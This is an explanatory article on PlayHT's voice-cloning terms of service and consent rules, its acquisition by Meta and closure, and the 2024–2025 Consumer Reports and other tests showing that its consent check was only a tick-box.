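# PlayHT's Voice-Cloning Consent Terms and the 2025 Consumer Reports Review

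## Voice cloning, PlayHT and the documents that governed it

PlayHT, also known as Play.ht and later as PlayAI, was an American company that sold synthetic speech online. Customers typed text and got back a recording of a computer-generated voice reading it. They could pick a stock voice or create a voice clone, a synthetic voice that is built from recordings of a real person and can read any text. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, tried the cloning tools of six companies and found that PlayHT and three others took the customer's word that they had the right to clone the voice. Meta bought PlayHT in the summer of 2025, and the service reportedly closed on December 31 of that year.

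### How voice cloning works

On its product page, PlayHT advertised voice clones made from 30 seconds of audio, which customers could upload or record in the browser, and recommended longer samples for a closer likeness. According to TechCrunch's *PlayAI clones voices on command* (2024), the most faithful clones needed 20 minutes of samples and a plan that cost $99 a month, or $49 a month with annual billing.

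The software then derives a model of the voice from the recording. PlayHT had already trained its speech models on millions of hours of human speech, co-founder Hammad Syed told TechCrunch, so the customer's half-minute sample only has to supply what is particular to one speaker, such as pitch, accent and pace. The customer can then reuse the resulting voice.

After that, the customer types text and the system reads it aloud in the cloned voice, even if the speaker never said any of the words. PlayHT's users could adjust the intonation and cadence, and programmers could add the voices to their own apps through an API, a connection that lets one program call on another. Speechify, a competitor, works in much the same way. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the consumer group, describes a process that takes a clip of 5 to 60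 seconds and produces an MP3 or WAV file.

Nothing in this sequence requires the speaker to be present. A clip from a podcast or campaign speech is enough if the sound is clean. The company therefore has to add any consent requirement separately, either as a rule for its customers or as an extra step in the product.

### What people use it for

Many lawful uses of voice cloning are fairly mundane. PlayHT pitched its clones to people who make voiceovers and podcasts and don't want to record every word. Businesses wanted synthetic voices for the telephone, and ETCentric's *Meta Platforms Acquires Real-Time Voice Tech Startup PlayAI* mentions Walgreens and Salesforce as partners in building agents that answer questions and schedule appointments. Other uses matter a great deal to the people concerned. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, gives the example of people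 who have lost the ability to speak and can communicate in their own voice again.

The most often cited misuse of voice cloning is a fake phone call from a relative in trouble. The Consumer Federation of America's testers had Speechify's voices perform one such script, in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail and begs the grandmother not to tell Mom and Dad. In another script, a boss stuck in a confidential meeting needs someone to buy five $100 gift cards immediately.

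During the 2024 New Hampshire primary, someone used software from ElevenLabs, another voice-cloning company, to imitate President Biden. Michigan Public (2024) mentioned the episode in its report on a British-American nonprofit's attempt to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. By then, ElevenLabs blocked cloning of the American and British politicians' voices but still produced those of the continental Europeans. In Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, said companies had made it far too easy to clone, use and sell a voice without permission.

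It is hard to establish how much money people lose to voice-cloning scams. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, counted nearly $2.7 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2023. The 2025 figure was $3.5 billion, about 30% more, and nearly one in three fraud reports that year concerned an imposter. Neither total shows how many of the scammers used AI. An imposter scam is any fraud in which the criminal poses as someone else, and many involve no voice at all. In a consumer alert, the FTC (2026) attributed part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to messages about unpaid road tolls.

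The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began labeling complaints as AI-related in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of almost $20.9 billion overall. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, the category in which the FBI describes criminals cloning a loved one's voice, account for a little over $5 million. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-assisted schemes in which criminals typically pose as an executive to obtain a payment, but that figure includes machine-written emails as well as cloned voices.

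Reported losses tied specifically to voice cloning are small compared with total losses to imposter scams, but they are probably underestimates. They depend on what victims report, and a person who believed the voice on the phone has little reason to report a clone. The FBI notes, in discussing investment scams, that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI's data also cannot show a trend, because it has no AI-related count for earlier years.

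### PlayHT from browser extension to closure

PlayHT began as a browser extension that read articles on the publishing site Medium aloud. Syed and Mahmoud Felfel, a former WhatsApp engineer, built it in 2016, and according to TechCrunch it had become a business a year later. For a time, much of its appeal came from other companies' voices. The Decoder's *AI-powered text-to-speech tool PlayHT offers custom voice cloning and collaboration features* describes a product that offered 832 voices from Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, with custom cloning as one feature among several. Cloning soon became a selling point itself. *Voice Clones Go Viral* lists Play.ht among four companies that had recently launched free services for cloning a speaker's voice from brief samples.

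Sources differ on when the company was founded. ETCentric, citing the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives 2021, while McKay, in *Meta Acquires PlayAI in Latest AI Talent Grab*, gives 2024. The later date cannot be right for the business as a whole, because PlayHT, Inc. was publishing user terms in June 2023. The dates may mark different events, such as the first product and the formal creation of the company.

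PlayHT gradually changed its name to PlayAI. Its home page, *AI Voice Generator*, already carried a PlayAI icon when it was archived in July 2024, and by November TechCrunch was treating PlayHT as the former name. That month the company, then with 40 employees, closed a $21 million funding round. In April 2025 it agreed to let Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection firm, train its tools on PlayHT's synthetic speech. Such a partnership can help expose a fake voice already in circulation, but it does not affect whether the speaker agreed to the clone.

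Bloomberg, citing an internal memo, reported in July 2025 that Meta had bought the company. Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI* reports that the whole team was to join Meta the following week, and that Meta wanted its work for AI characters, wearable devices and other audio products. The companies did not disclose a price. McKay and ETCentric both describe the deal as an "acquihire", a purchase that a large company makes mainly to get the staff, and what later happened to the product is consistent with that description.

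Customers had to leave PlayHT quickly. Kore.ai, which offered PlayHT's voices in its contact-centre software, told its users in *Important Update* that PlayHT had ended support for its voice API and that they should switch by 15 July 2025. Aggarwal (2025), in *Best PlayHT Alternative After Meta Acquisition*, dates the API's end to 26 July and writes that the whole platform would close on 31 December. Gibbs (2026), in *Migrate from PlayHT to Inworld Realtime TTS After Shutdown*, writes that it did close that day and that PlayHT deleted users' voice data afterwards. ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026* also reports that the service has closed but dates the API's end to 31 December, which is hard to reconcile with Kore.ai's notice.

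Aggarwal, Gibbs and ElevenLabs all wrote for competitors that hoped to win PlayHT's stranded customers, so their dates deserve some caution. Still, they agree enough that PlayHT probably closed by the end of 2025. Only Gibbs reports the deletion of voice data. This matters because deletion would have removed any clones that users had made without consent, though not the audio they had already downloaded.

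### The documents

PlayHT set out its rules in several places, and the documents did not all carry the same legal weight:

- 1 June 2023: PlayHT's *Terms of Service* (2023), the contract that users accepted by clicking a button or just by using the service, and in which they vouched for their right to whatever they uploaded.
- No separate date: the Community Standards, which the 2023 terms made part of the contract.
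- No separate date: the Infringement Policy, also part of the 2023 contract, which governed complaints from people who believed that content on the service violated their rights.
- Undated: PlayHT's *Ethical AI*, a public statement of principles under which users could clone only their own voice or one they had explicit permission to use.
- 10 July 2025: PlayAI's *End User Terms of Service* (2025), a later version of the contract, with rules on acceptable use and a procedure for infringement claims in the text itself.

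The 2023 terms look like an unfinished draft in places. PlayHT gave a web address for its privacy policy but left blanks where the addresses of the Community Standards and the Infringement Policy should be, so users could not have learned from the contract what those two documents required. The clause on closing an account still contains a drafter's instruction to "describe termination process". These errors suggest that nobody checked the text closely before publishing it, though they don't make the contract void.

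The contractual status of the Ethical AI page is less clear. PlayHT did not name the page in the 2023 contract, but it included a general clause covering any additional policies or guidelines it might post for the service, and a lawyer could argue that the page was one of them. Syed used some of the page's phrases almost word for word in his answers to TechCrunch, so those phrases were in use by November 2024, though the page itself may have been posted later.

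The 2025 terms are dated 10 July, two days before the date ElevenLabs gives for the sale to Meta. Both contracts normally required 30 days' notice before material changes applied to existing users. If PlayHT posted the new terms on 10 July, they would have applied to those users from around 9 August, when the API was already off, according to Aggarwal. Consumer Reports ran its test in March 2025, before the new terms were issued, so the 2023 terms applied unless PlayHT had revised them in the meantime.

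### A promise of consent and a check of consent

Proof News found in 2024 that PlayHT required users to tick an "I agree" box stating that they had "all the necessary rights or consents to clone and use this voice". PlayHT relied on this statement, a practice called self-attestation, and did nothing to check whether it was true. A TechCrunch reporter had no trouble cloning Kamala Harris's voice from a recording.

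A promise of this kind tells an honest customer what the rule is and gives the company grounds to act if a customer lied. Syed told TechCrunch that when someone reported a clone made without consent, the company blocked the user and removed the voice. But the company can do this only after the clone exists and somebody notices it. The people most likely to misuse a voice are also the least likely to be deterred by a tick-box. The person whose voice is cloned is not a party to the contract and may never hear that anyone made the promise.

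A technical consent check takes place before a voice is cloned. Hugging Face's version, called a voice consent gate, lets the system copy a voice only when the speaker has explicitly said that they consent. Speakers usually consent by reading aloud a set text, called a consent statement. TechRadar's *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app* says that Descript, an audio-editing service, requires recorded consent from the person whose voice the user wants to clone, and calls services with this requirement outliers.

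To be effective, a consent check has to confirm that the recording contains the right words, or any clip will pass. It also has to match the voice in the statement to the voice in the sample, or a scammer can read the statement himself and upload someone else's speech. Even then, a clone made with another company's tool might be able to read the statement convincingly.

As the Consumer Federation of America describes it, Speechify's product failed the first of these tests. The company showed users a script to read, but its software did not verify that they had read it, so they could say anything. They could also skip the reading by uploading an audio file. That left only a tick-box much like PlayHT's, although the screen showing the script could lead people to believe there were further checks.

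Checks also burden honest users. Someone who has lost the ability to speak and has only old recordings is among the people voice cloning can help most, but they cannot read a consent statement aloud. A company that insists on a spoken statement will have to turn that customer away or accept other proof, perhaps identity documents that an employee reviews, which is slower and more expensive than making a clone in 30 seconds.

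## What PlayHT's terms required of users

PlayHT did not mention voice cloning in either version of its terms. It described the service as a way to generate audio with synthetic voices, and a recording of someone speaking fell under the same rules as any other upload. In 2023 PlayHT called everything that users submitted "User Content". In 2025 PlayAI split the term in two, with "User-Submitted Content" for what goes in, such as a voice sample or a script, and "User-Generated Content" for the audio that comes out. These are the clauses that matter most for cloning:

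| Subject | June 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to uploads | 9.2: user owns the upload or has the necessary rights and consents; no violation of privacy or publicity rights | 6.2(i), 9.2(4): user has full authority over the upload and must obtain and maintain all required consents |
| Impersonation and fraud | No express ban in the main text | 6.2(k): express ban |
| Passing AI audio off as human | No rule | 6.2(l): express ban |
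| Policing content | 9.3: PlayHT may screen or remove, but need not | 9.3, 14.4: PlayAI may remove, but does not monitor |
| Closing accounts | 13.2: automatic loss of access after any breach; PlayHT may also close any account at will | 12.2: PlayAI may close any account at will |
| Complaints from outsiders | 11: any third-party right | 10: intellectual property only |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | 14: user covers PlayHT's costs | 13: user covers PlayAI's costs |
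| Outside testing | 6.2: no security tests, no published benchmarks | 6.2(f), (g): only with permission |

### Rights and consents

Section 9.2 of the 2023 terms required users to warrant, or contractually promise, that they had created and owned the upload or had the "necessary licenses, rights, consents, and permissions" for PlayHT to use it. They also promised that neither the upload nor its use would violate anyone's rights, including privacy and the right of publicity. Under many US state laws, the right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their identity, often including their voice.

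The "or else" leaves a gap when someone records a colleague on his own phone. He created the recording and probably owns it, so he could claim to have kept the first promise without asking the colleague. Whether he broke the second depends on the colleague's privacy and publicity rights under local law. PlayHT could answer that the same clause required full authority over "all of the elements" of an upload, and that the speaker's voice is one of those elements. That reading is reasonable, but a customer without legal training would be unlikely to arrive at it.

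PlayAI narrowed the gap in 2025 with clause 9.2(4), which required users to have and maintain all required rights and consents, whoever made the recording. The duty to maintain consent is useful because a speaker may agree and later change her mind. But the clause did not specify whose consent a user needed, so that still depends on law outside the contract. The clause also concerns consent to provide the recording, and someone who lets a friend share a recording of her wedding speech may not expect a machine to use it to read other words in her voice.

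Other companies had already written clearer rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the study of politicians' voices that Michigan Public covered, compares the policies of six cloning tools. Descript told customers not to clone "a non-consenting speaker". ElevenLabs and Speechify both required the speaker's explicit consent, though only for "deceptive or misleading" clones. LOVO, another voice-cloning company, required written permission from every identifiable person, according to Proof News. PlayHT's customers had to work out from the word "consents", or from the box they ticked when they made a clone, that they needed to ask the speaker.

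But clearer wording alone doesn't stop anyone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got a convincing clip in all 40 of its attempts with Speechify, which had an explicit rule, and in all 40 with PlayHT, which had none.

### Impersonation, fraud and the Community Standards

The main text of PlayHT's 2023 terms did not expressly ban impersonation or fraud, but section 6.2 prohibited users from breaking the law through the service or taking "any action that risks harm to others". A scammer who cloned a voice to ask for bail money would break both rules. The rules apply less clearly to a legal hoax that does no obvious damage, such as a fake recording of a local official praising a rival.

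A ban on impersonation would naturally have gone in the Community Standards, which PlayHT made part of the 2023 contract without giving their address. The best evidence about their contents is a May 2024 review by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which searched the six companies' websites for explicit rules against cloning without consent, misleading content and attempts to influence elections. PlayHT was the only company with no rule on any of these subjects. The only PlayHT document the Center cites is the terms of service, so its researchers either found no Community Standards or did not look for them.

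Two news reports repeated the finding, but both relied on the Center's research, so they don't independently confirm it. Global News' *Convincing AI deepfakes of politicians are getting easier, report warns* (2024) added that Invideo AI, a video tool, also lacked a rule against cloning without consent. Michigan Public reported that PlayHT had no such policies, which is slightly overstated because the warranty in 9.2 did cover consents and publicity rights. PlayHT did not respond to either outlet.

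PlayHT may never have published the Community Standards, or even written them. If they existed and banned impersonation, PlayHT would have had trouble enforcing the ban against customers who could not find it.

In 2025 PlayAI dropped all mention of Community Standards and put its rules on acceptable use in the contract itself. Section 6.2 barred users from uploading anything they lacked full authority to use (i), generating audio that clearly violated someone else's rights (j), and using or distributing audio in a way that infringed those rights (m). It also banned harassment, "false impersonation or representation" and fraud (k).

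PlayHT's terms did not define false impersonation. A scam call is an obvious case, but a comedian's parody of a politician is harder to classify, particularly if the audience knows it is a joke.

The rule in 6.2(l) against passing AI audio off as human-made applies even when the speaker has agreed to the cloning. A podcaster who clones her own voice to fix a botched sentence, and lets listeners assume she recorded it, arguably breaks the rule. Yet PlayHT had advertised cloning to podcasters for roughly this purpose. PlayAI may have meant to ban only deliberate deception, but the clause is not limited to that.

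### When each version applied

The 2023 terms were probably still in force in June 2024, when Proof News quoted a disclaimer from PlayHT's terms that matches section 9.3 of the 2023 text word for word. PlayAI later reworded the disclaimer.

It is less certain which version of the terms applied after July 2025. In November 2025 both were still online at different PlayHT addresses. PlayAI wrote the newer version to cover the products on both of its websites, so that version more likely governed the final months. But the older page had no notice that PlayHT had replaced it.

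Consumer Reports had published its test by 17 March 2025, when IT Brew published *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). PlayAI issued its new terms almost four months later, and nothing shows that the test prompted them. The company also added rules on export controls, refunds for European customers and services hosted by business partners, none of which concern consent to cloning, so the update looks like a general overhaul. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommends that companies add a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent, but PlayAI's new terms do not mention one.

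### The Ethical AI page

PlayHT's Ethical AI page, which was separate from the main contract, required explicit permission to clone anyone else's voice. This was the company's plainest rule on cloning, and it was stricter than either version of the terms. Users needed permission even if they had made the recording themselves, and even if no law required them to ask.

On the same page, the company prohibited fraud, scams and manipulative political content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found no such rules in May 2024, so the company probably added the page after that. The page was online by March 2025, when TechRadar quoted it.

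In 2025 the page probably lost any legal force it had and became just a public statement. That year PlayAI dropped the 2023 contract's general clause on additional policies, which had been the strongest basis for arguing that the page bound users. The 2025 contract still referred to policies "incorporated by reference", but it did not incorporate this one.

PlayHT also said the rule was meant to prevent copyright infringement, which is an odd reason. Copyright can protect a recording or a script, but it protects a voice poorly. Messo finds in *The Unauthorised Commercial Use of Person's Voice* that international copyright law is ineffective here because of its fixation requirement, which limits copyright to works put into a lasting form and so excludes a voice in itself.

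The company also guaranteed that every clone was "exclusive to its creator", meaning the customer who made the clone, not the person whose voice was cloned.

TechRadar's reporter tested the promise on PlayKit, a PlayHT app. He uploaded film monologues by Benedict Cumberbatch and Al Pacino and had usable clones of both actors in less than a minute. The app also came with ready-made clones of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. PlayHT's rule applied to users, so the company did not strictly break it by offering these voices, but it is hard to believe that either man had given explicit permission.

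PlayHT's promises about enforcement seem to conflict with its contract. On its Ethical AI page, PlayHT claimed to enforce a strict moderation policy and to have "robust mechanisms" for detecting whether its technology had produced a voice. It promised to trace the audio and act if someone reported misuse. But in section 14.4 of the 2025 terms, PlayAI told users that it "does not monitor or police" their content.

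Companies often disclaim a duty to monitor content to avoid being sued over something they missed. PlayAI went further and said it did not monitor content at all. That statement and its claim of "stringent" moderation could both be true if the company looked at content only after a complaint, but few readers would take "stringent" to mean that.

PlayHT's *Privacy Notice* (2025), dated the same day as the new terms, offers some support for this reading. The company listed voice samples among the data it might use to enforce its terms. For fraud monitoring, it listed names, addresses, usernames and login details, but no voice samples. That would fit with PlayHT watching for suspicious accounts and examining audio only when it had a reason to.

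### PlayHT's powers and the user's liability

Both versions of the terms gave PlayHT wide powers over content but almost no duty to use them. Under section 9.3 of the 2023 terms, PlayHT could screen, edit, remove or block content at any time and without notice. It could act on a mere allegation that a user had violated someone's rights. The 2025 terms no longer mentioned screening or allegations, but PlayAI could still remove anything it considered objectionable, so the change probably made little practical difference.

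The rules on closing accounts changed more. Under section 13.2 of the 2023 terms, a user who broke any rule automatically lost permission to use the service, though this had no practical effect until PlayHT noticed the breach and closed the account. PlayHT also barred anyone it had removed for a breach from returning under another name. In 2025 PlayAI dropped this automatic loss of permission but kept the power to close any account for any reason. New users still had to promise that the company had never suspended or removed them.

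Both contracts required users to indemnify the company against claims arising from misuse. If someone sued PlayHT over a clone of her voice, the customer who made the clone would have to pay for the company's defence and any damages. PlayHT's 2023 terms expressly included claims about publicity and privacy rights, while PlayAI's 2025 terms covered them through a general reference to other people's "intellectual property or other rights".

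The indemnity set no limit on what a user might owe, but PlayHT limited its own liability to each user. In 2023 the limit was $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. PlayAI removed the $100 minimum in 2025, so someone on a free plan might have been able to recover nothing.

An indemnity is worth far less from a scammer with a false name and no money than from a large business with money and a reputation to protect. PlayHT could still have had to bear the cost of a scammer's misuse, which gave it some financial reason to prevent misuse, though perhaps not a strong one if few victims could trace a clone back to the company.

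### A neighbour's voice

Suppose a man finds a one-minute video his neighbour made about her garden. Without asking her, he uploads the audio to PlayHT, ticks the consent box and clones her voice.

Under the 2023 terms, a user breaks section 9.2 by uploading a clip of another person's voice if he neither owns the clip nor has that person's permission to use it. He may also violate the person's privacy or publicity rights, depending on the applicable law and what he does with the voice. His permission to use PlayHT ends automatically under section 13.2, even if the company doesn't know about the breach.

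Under the 2025 terms, the upload breaks sections 6.2(i) and 9.2(4). If he then uses the clone to phone her sister and ask for money, he also breaks the rules against impersonation, fraud and passing AI audio off as human. If he only uses the clone for a birthday joke and tells everyone how he did it, he probably doesn't break those rules, but the upload still breaches the terms.

PlayHT may delete the recording, block the clone and close his account under either version. It doesn't have to do any of these things.

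The neighbour is in a much weaker position. She first has to find out that the clone exists and which company's software made it. Proof News pointed out that an ordinary person has no clear way to trace a clone to a particular tool. Its 2024 review found that ElevenLabs was the only publicly accessible service that let people check whether its software had produced a clip. PlayHT claimed it could identify its own audio, but the neighbour would have to suspect PlayHT before she could ask it to check.

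The neighbour's right to complain became narrower in 2025. In section 11 of the 2023 terms, PlayHT invited complaints about violations of "any third-party right", which would include privacy, and referred people to the Infringement Policy for the procedure. In section 10 of the 2025 terms, PlayAI set out a full procedure, but only for people who own or control an intellectual property right. She would have to declare under penalty of perjury that she owned or controlled such a right, or had authority to act for someone who did.

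She could probably do so, since she made the video and likely owns the copyright in it. If the man had recorded her over the garden fence, she would probably have no copyright to rely on. She might argue that the right of publicity is a form of intellectual property, and PlayHT's 2023 list of rights grouped the two together, but PlayAI would not have to agree.

She would also have to identify where the material was on the service. She can't see a clone in someone else's private account, so she has no page to point to, as she would with a song on a public website. The clone might also be gone by the time she complained, since Proof News found in 2024 that PlayHT deleted free users' clones after an hour. Deletion limits later use of the clone but doesn't remove audio the user has already downloaded.

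If her notice succeeded, the man could file a counter-notice stating that PlayAI had removed the material by mistake. PlayAI would then restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless she went to court. PlayAI could also send him her original notice, including her address, phone number and email. This could be dangerous if a stranger or an abusive former partner had made the clone, though it hardly matters between neighbours.

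A person whose voice a customer uploaded probably can't sue that customer for breaking PlayHT's terms, because the customer made those promises to PlayHT and not to her. An outsider can normally enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give her that right. PlayHT knew how to write such a clause, because its 2023 terms let Apple enforce them against users of PlayHT's iPhone app. The terms gave no similar right to people whose voices customers uploaded.

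As an outsider, the neighbour never agreed to private arbitration or to the limit on PlayHT's liability, so she could take the man or the company to court under whatever rights the law gives her. A commentary from Duquesne University on a recent ruling suggests that voice actors and others in their position may do better with state claims than with federal ones. In Britain or the European Union, she might also ask the company to delete her voice as personal data. PlayHT acknowledged a right to deletion in its privacy notice, at least where the company decided how to use the data. These rights don't come from the man's promise, and she might have had them even if PlayHT had never asked him for it.

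### Restrictions on outside testing

A reviewer who wanted to check whether PlayHT enforced its rules normally had to open an account and accept the same terms as other users. In 2023 PlayHT barred users from running "any security or vulnerability test" and from publishing benchmarks or information about the service's performance. In 2025 PlayAI allowed both with permission. The restrictions did not apply where the law prohibited such restrictions.

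Whether a consent test counts as a security test is debatable. A reviewer who uploads a recording and finds that ticking a box is enough to clone the voice has used the product normally, without trying to break into anything. Publishing the result is riskier, because a report on how convincing the clones were could count as performance information.

How easily users can keep the promise about rights and consents also depends on whose voice they clone. Consumer Reports used existing audio of one of its own employees, according to IT Brew, so it could get the speaker's agreement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used public videos of politicians, which made the promise much harder to keep.

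Both organisations and Proof News published their findings anyway, but a graduate student or freelance reporter without a lawyer might be more cautious. Asking for permission, as the 2025 terms allowed, would not necessarily help, because the company could refuse or tighten its checks before the test began.

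## How consent was checked, and what Consumer Reports found

PlayHT had required its customers to hold the necessary consents since at least June 2023. On 10 March 2025, Consumer Reports published *AI Voice Cloning: Do These 6 Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a report by Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at the organisation. She examined what PlayHT and five other companies did to make sure customers had consent, and found that PlayHT only asked customers to confirm that they had it.

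### How the study worked

The six companies were Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports picked them because their tools were free or cheap and their safeguards differed. Brookman (2025), its director of technology policy, gave these reasons to a US Senate subcommittee two months later in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

Researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each company's service, using audio that was already public. This put them in much the same position as a scammer with a clip from social media.

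The result holds even though the employee presumably agreed to all this, because the companies had no way of knowing that. If a product doesn't require evidence of consent, someone who lies about having consent can use it just as easily.

Gedye also recorded what each company asked for when a customer opened an account and how much it charged for a clone. She read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions in November 2024. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the study, she asked how they used customers' data, how they secured it and how they prevented unauthorised clones.

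Some companies reserved the right to train their models on customers' voices or share the recordings with others. Some also described practices to Consumer Reports that were more protective than their written policies, and Consumer Reports had to rely on those descriptions. PlayHT likewise relied on its customers' word about consent.

### Making a clone on PlayHT

To open a PlayHT account, a customer had to give a name, an email address, or both. Neither reliably identifies a person, since anyone can invent a name and open a free email account in minutes. Cloning was free, so PlayHT didn't need a payment card either. The customer then uploaded the audio and confirmed that they had the right to use it, and PlayHT made the clone.

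Consumer Reports used the same wording for all four companies that relied on the last step, saying that the customer ticked a box confirming "the legal right to clone the voice" or made a similar statement. When Proof News looked at PlayHT's box in June 2024, customers also had to agree not to violate any copyrights or rights of publicity. NBC Miami, which carried an NBC News story on the study, reported that customers confirmed they had the speaker's authorisation. This simplifies the statement, because a right to use a recording is not the same as the speaker's permission.

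PlayHT's listing in Microsoft's app store offered every user ten voices and 10,000 words a month for free, but Proof News found that free users could keep only one clone at a time. The difference hardly matters to a scammer, because a phone call asking for bail money takes one voice and perhaps a hundred words.

PlayHT's phone app, PlayKit, cost $5.99 a week after a three-day trial, but TechRadar's reporter cloned a voice without starting the trial. He uploaded a video of between 30 seconds and a minute from his photo library. He doesn't mention a consent box, so the app may have asked for even less than the website, or he may have left that detail out.

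### Recorded statements and manual review

Consumer Reports' findings cover PlayHT's free voice cloning. PlayHT also sold more faithful clones on a paid plan, and it may have asked those customers for a recorded consent statement. In 2024, ElevenLabs required customers of its $99-a-month professional version to pass a voice verification step called a "voice CAPTCHA", while those on its $5 plan only had to tick a box.

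There is little evidence that PlayHT did the same. The only hint is in *PlayHT Voice Cloning*, an entry in a third-party directory of AI tools, which advises customers to record a couple of hours of speech and to add a consent statement if they are cloning their own voice. This is strange because a consent statement matters most when the customer is cloning someone else's voice. The advice may be a garbled version of a real requirement, or it may be only general guidance.

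In July 2024, PlayAI's home page contained a one-sentence promise to keep its technology responsible and safe, but nothing about a consent check. PlayHT probably did not require a recorded statement by then, though it may have required one for an earlier, slower product.

In 2023, PlayHT's chief executive, Syed, told Understanding AI for *I cloned my voice with AI* that the company manually reviewed the audio customers uploaded. He said it also automatically detected attempts to generate racist or sexually explicit speech.

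At the time, the author had to upload a 30-minute video of himself reading and wait a few hours for his clone, which left time for an employee to listen to the recording. The employee might have recognised a film star but could not have known whether an unfamiliar voice belonged to the customer, so manual review would have done little to protect ordinary people.

By March 2025, PlayHT was accepting even clips of film stars. A TechRadar reporter cloned two stars' voices so quickly that it is hard to see how anyone at the company could have listened to the clips first. PlayHT had either dropped its manual review or was doing it only after creating the clone.

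### The six companies compared

| Company | Account details | Price of a clone | Consent check in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Name or email, or both | Free | Self-attestation |
| Speechify | Name or email, or both | Free | Self-attestation |
| Lovo | Name or email, or both | Free | Self-attestation |
| ElevenLabs | Contact and payment details | $5 | Self-attestation |
| Descript | Name or email, or both | Free | Recorded consent statement |
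| Resemble AI | More than a name and email | $1 | Live recording for the first clone |

The account details for ElevenLabs come from the company's own *An update on our preparation for elections*. Resemble AI's $1 fee suggests it too collected payment details. A fee this small won't deter a criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars, but a card payment can help investigators identify who made a clone.

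PlayHT, Speechify and Lovo had the weakest safeguards of the six. They charged nothing, asked for almost no identifying information and did not check consent.

The checks at Descript and Resemble AI were stronger, but a determined user could defeat them. Descript has the speaker say that they want the company to create an artificial version of their voice, then read a few lines about the Earth. In 2023, according to Understanding AI, Descript also checked that the voice in the statement matched the voice in the training audio. PlayHT made no such comparison in any of the published tests.

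Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman told the Senate that both Descript and Resemble AI required customers to speak a specific phrase. IT Brew and NBC Miami report that Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, and they mention a set statement only for Descript. The table follows the two news reports because they describe each company's check separately, while Brookman described both together and may have been simplifying.

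Because of the same check, some news outlets wrote that four companies had failed and others wrote five. Consumer Reports counted the four companies with no technical consent check. NBC News counted companies whose safeguards were easy to bypass, which made Resemble AI the fifth. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* repeats NBC's figure of five and then names Consumer Reports' four, without explaining the difference.

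Counting four failures better reflects whether companies tried to check consent, while counting five better reflects whether their checks would stop a persistent user. The count of five may be a little harsh on Resemble AI. IT Brew reports that the clone the researchers got by bypassing the company's check was not a "compelling" impersonation. PlayHT is among the failures in both counts.

### How the companies replied

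Several of the companies defended their practices in their answers to Gedye, according to Claburn, who covered the study for The Register, a technology news site. Not all of them replied, and it is unclear whether PlayHT did. PlayHT did not immediately respond to Claburn, and it had not responded to Proof News the year before.

ElevenLabs gave the most detailed answer on record, telling Consumer Reports that it screened customers, used its voice CAPTCHA and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It was also adding signed metadata to its audio, which can help show where a clip came from but not whether the speaker consented. These measures would do little for a private person whose voice someone cloned on the $5 plan, because the block covered only public figures and, in 2024, the voice CAPTCHA applied only to the professional version.

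Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation, but the researchers got past its check easily.

### Pranks as a selling point

Gedye also looked at the companies' advertising and found a PlayHT blog post that listed "pranks" among the uses for its AI voice tools. Speechify suggested prank phone calls and told readers that pretending to be someone else was the best way to prank their friends.

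PlayHT suggested pranks as a use while relying on its customers to decide whose voices they could clone. A prank usually depends on the other person not knowing what is going on, and a caller using a cloned voice would be impersonating a real person. Still, one word in a blog post is weak evidence that PlayHT wanted customers to deceive people. Most pranks are harmless, and the company also sold hundreds of stock voices. A prank call in a cartoon voice, for example, doesn't copy anyone.

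### Two tests from 2024

PlayHT had also accepted other people's voices in earlier tests. Two organisations each tested it the year before the Consumer Reports review, along with ElevenLabs, Speechify and Descript.

For its May 2024 test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate chose the six publicly available tools with the most web traffic. Its researchers edited videos of the eight politicians into samples of about two minutes each, then tried to make each tool read five false statements in each voice. The statements included a warning not to vote because of bomb threats and an admission of misusing campaign funds. This made 40 tests per tool and 240 in all. A test counted as a safety failure if the tool produced a convincing clip that at least two researchers agreed could mislead people.

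The tools failed 193 of the 240 tests, or 80%. PlayHT and Speechify failed all of their tests, Invideo AI failed 38, Descript 34, Veed 27 and ElevenLabs 14.

PlayHT's score is closer to eight failures to stop a voice from being copied, plus a failure to block any of the five statements, than to 40 separate failures. The researchers had only one sample for each politician, and a clone that can produce one sentence can normally produce the other four. None of the statements was racist or sexually explicit, so the test doesn't show whether the filter that Syed described in 2023 worked.

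Descript, Invideo AI and Veed all required a specific spoken statement before cloning a voice. The researchers got around this requirement and produced convincing clips in 99 of 120 tests. The other 21 tests also produced clips, but these were not convincing, so the requirement did not block any of the tests outright.

ElevenLabs did better by recognising the voices. It blocked all 25 attempts to clone American and British politicians, but 14 of the 15 attempts with politicians from the European Union succeeded. A list of famous voices can work for the people on it. PlayHT did not block any of the eight politicians' voices, although they included the sitting US president and his predecessor. After the Center published its results, Newsday carried a report that only ElevenLabs had responded to requests for comment.

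Proof News reviewed eight tools in June 2024. Its reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with each one and noted anything that might stop an ordinary user from doing so without consent. They called PlayHT the most permissive tool they tested.

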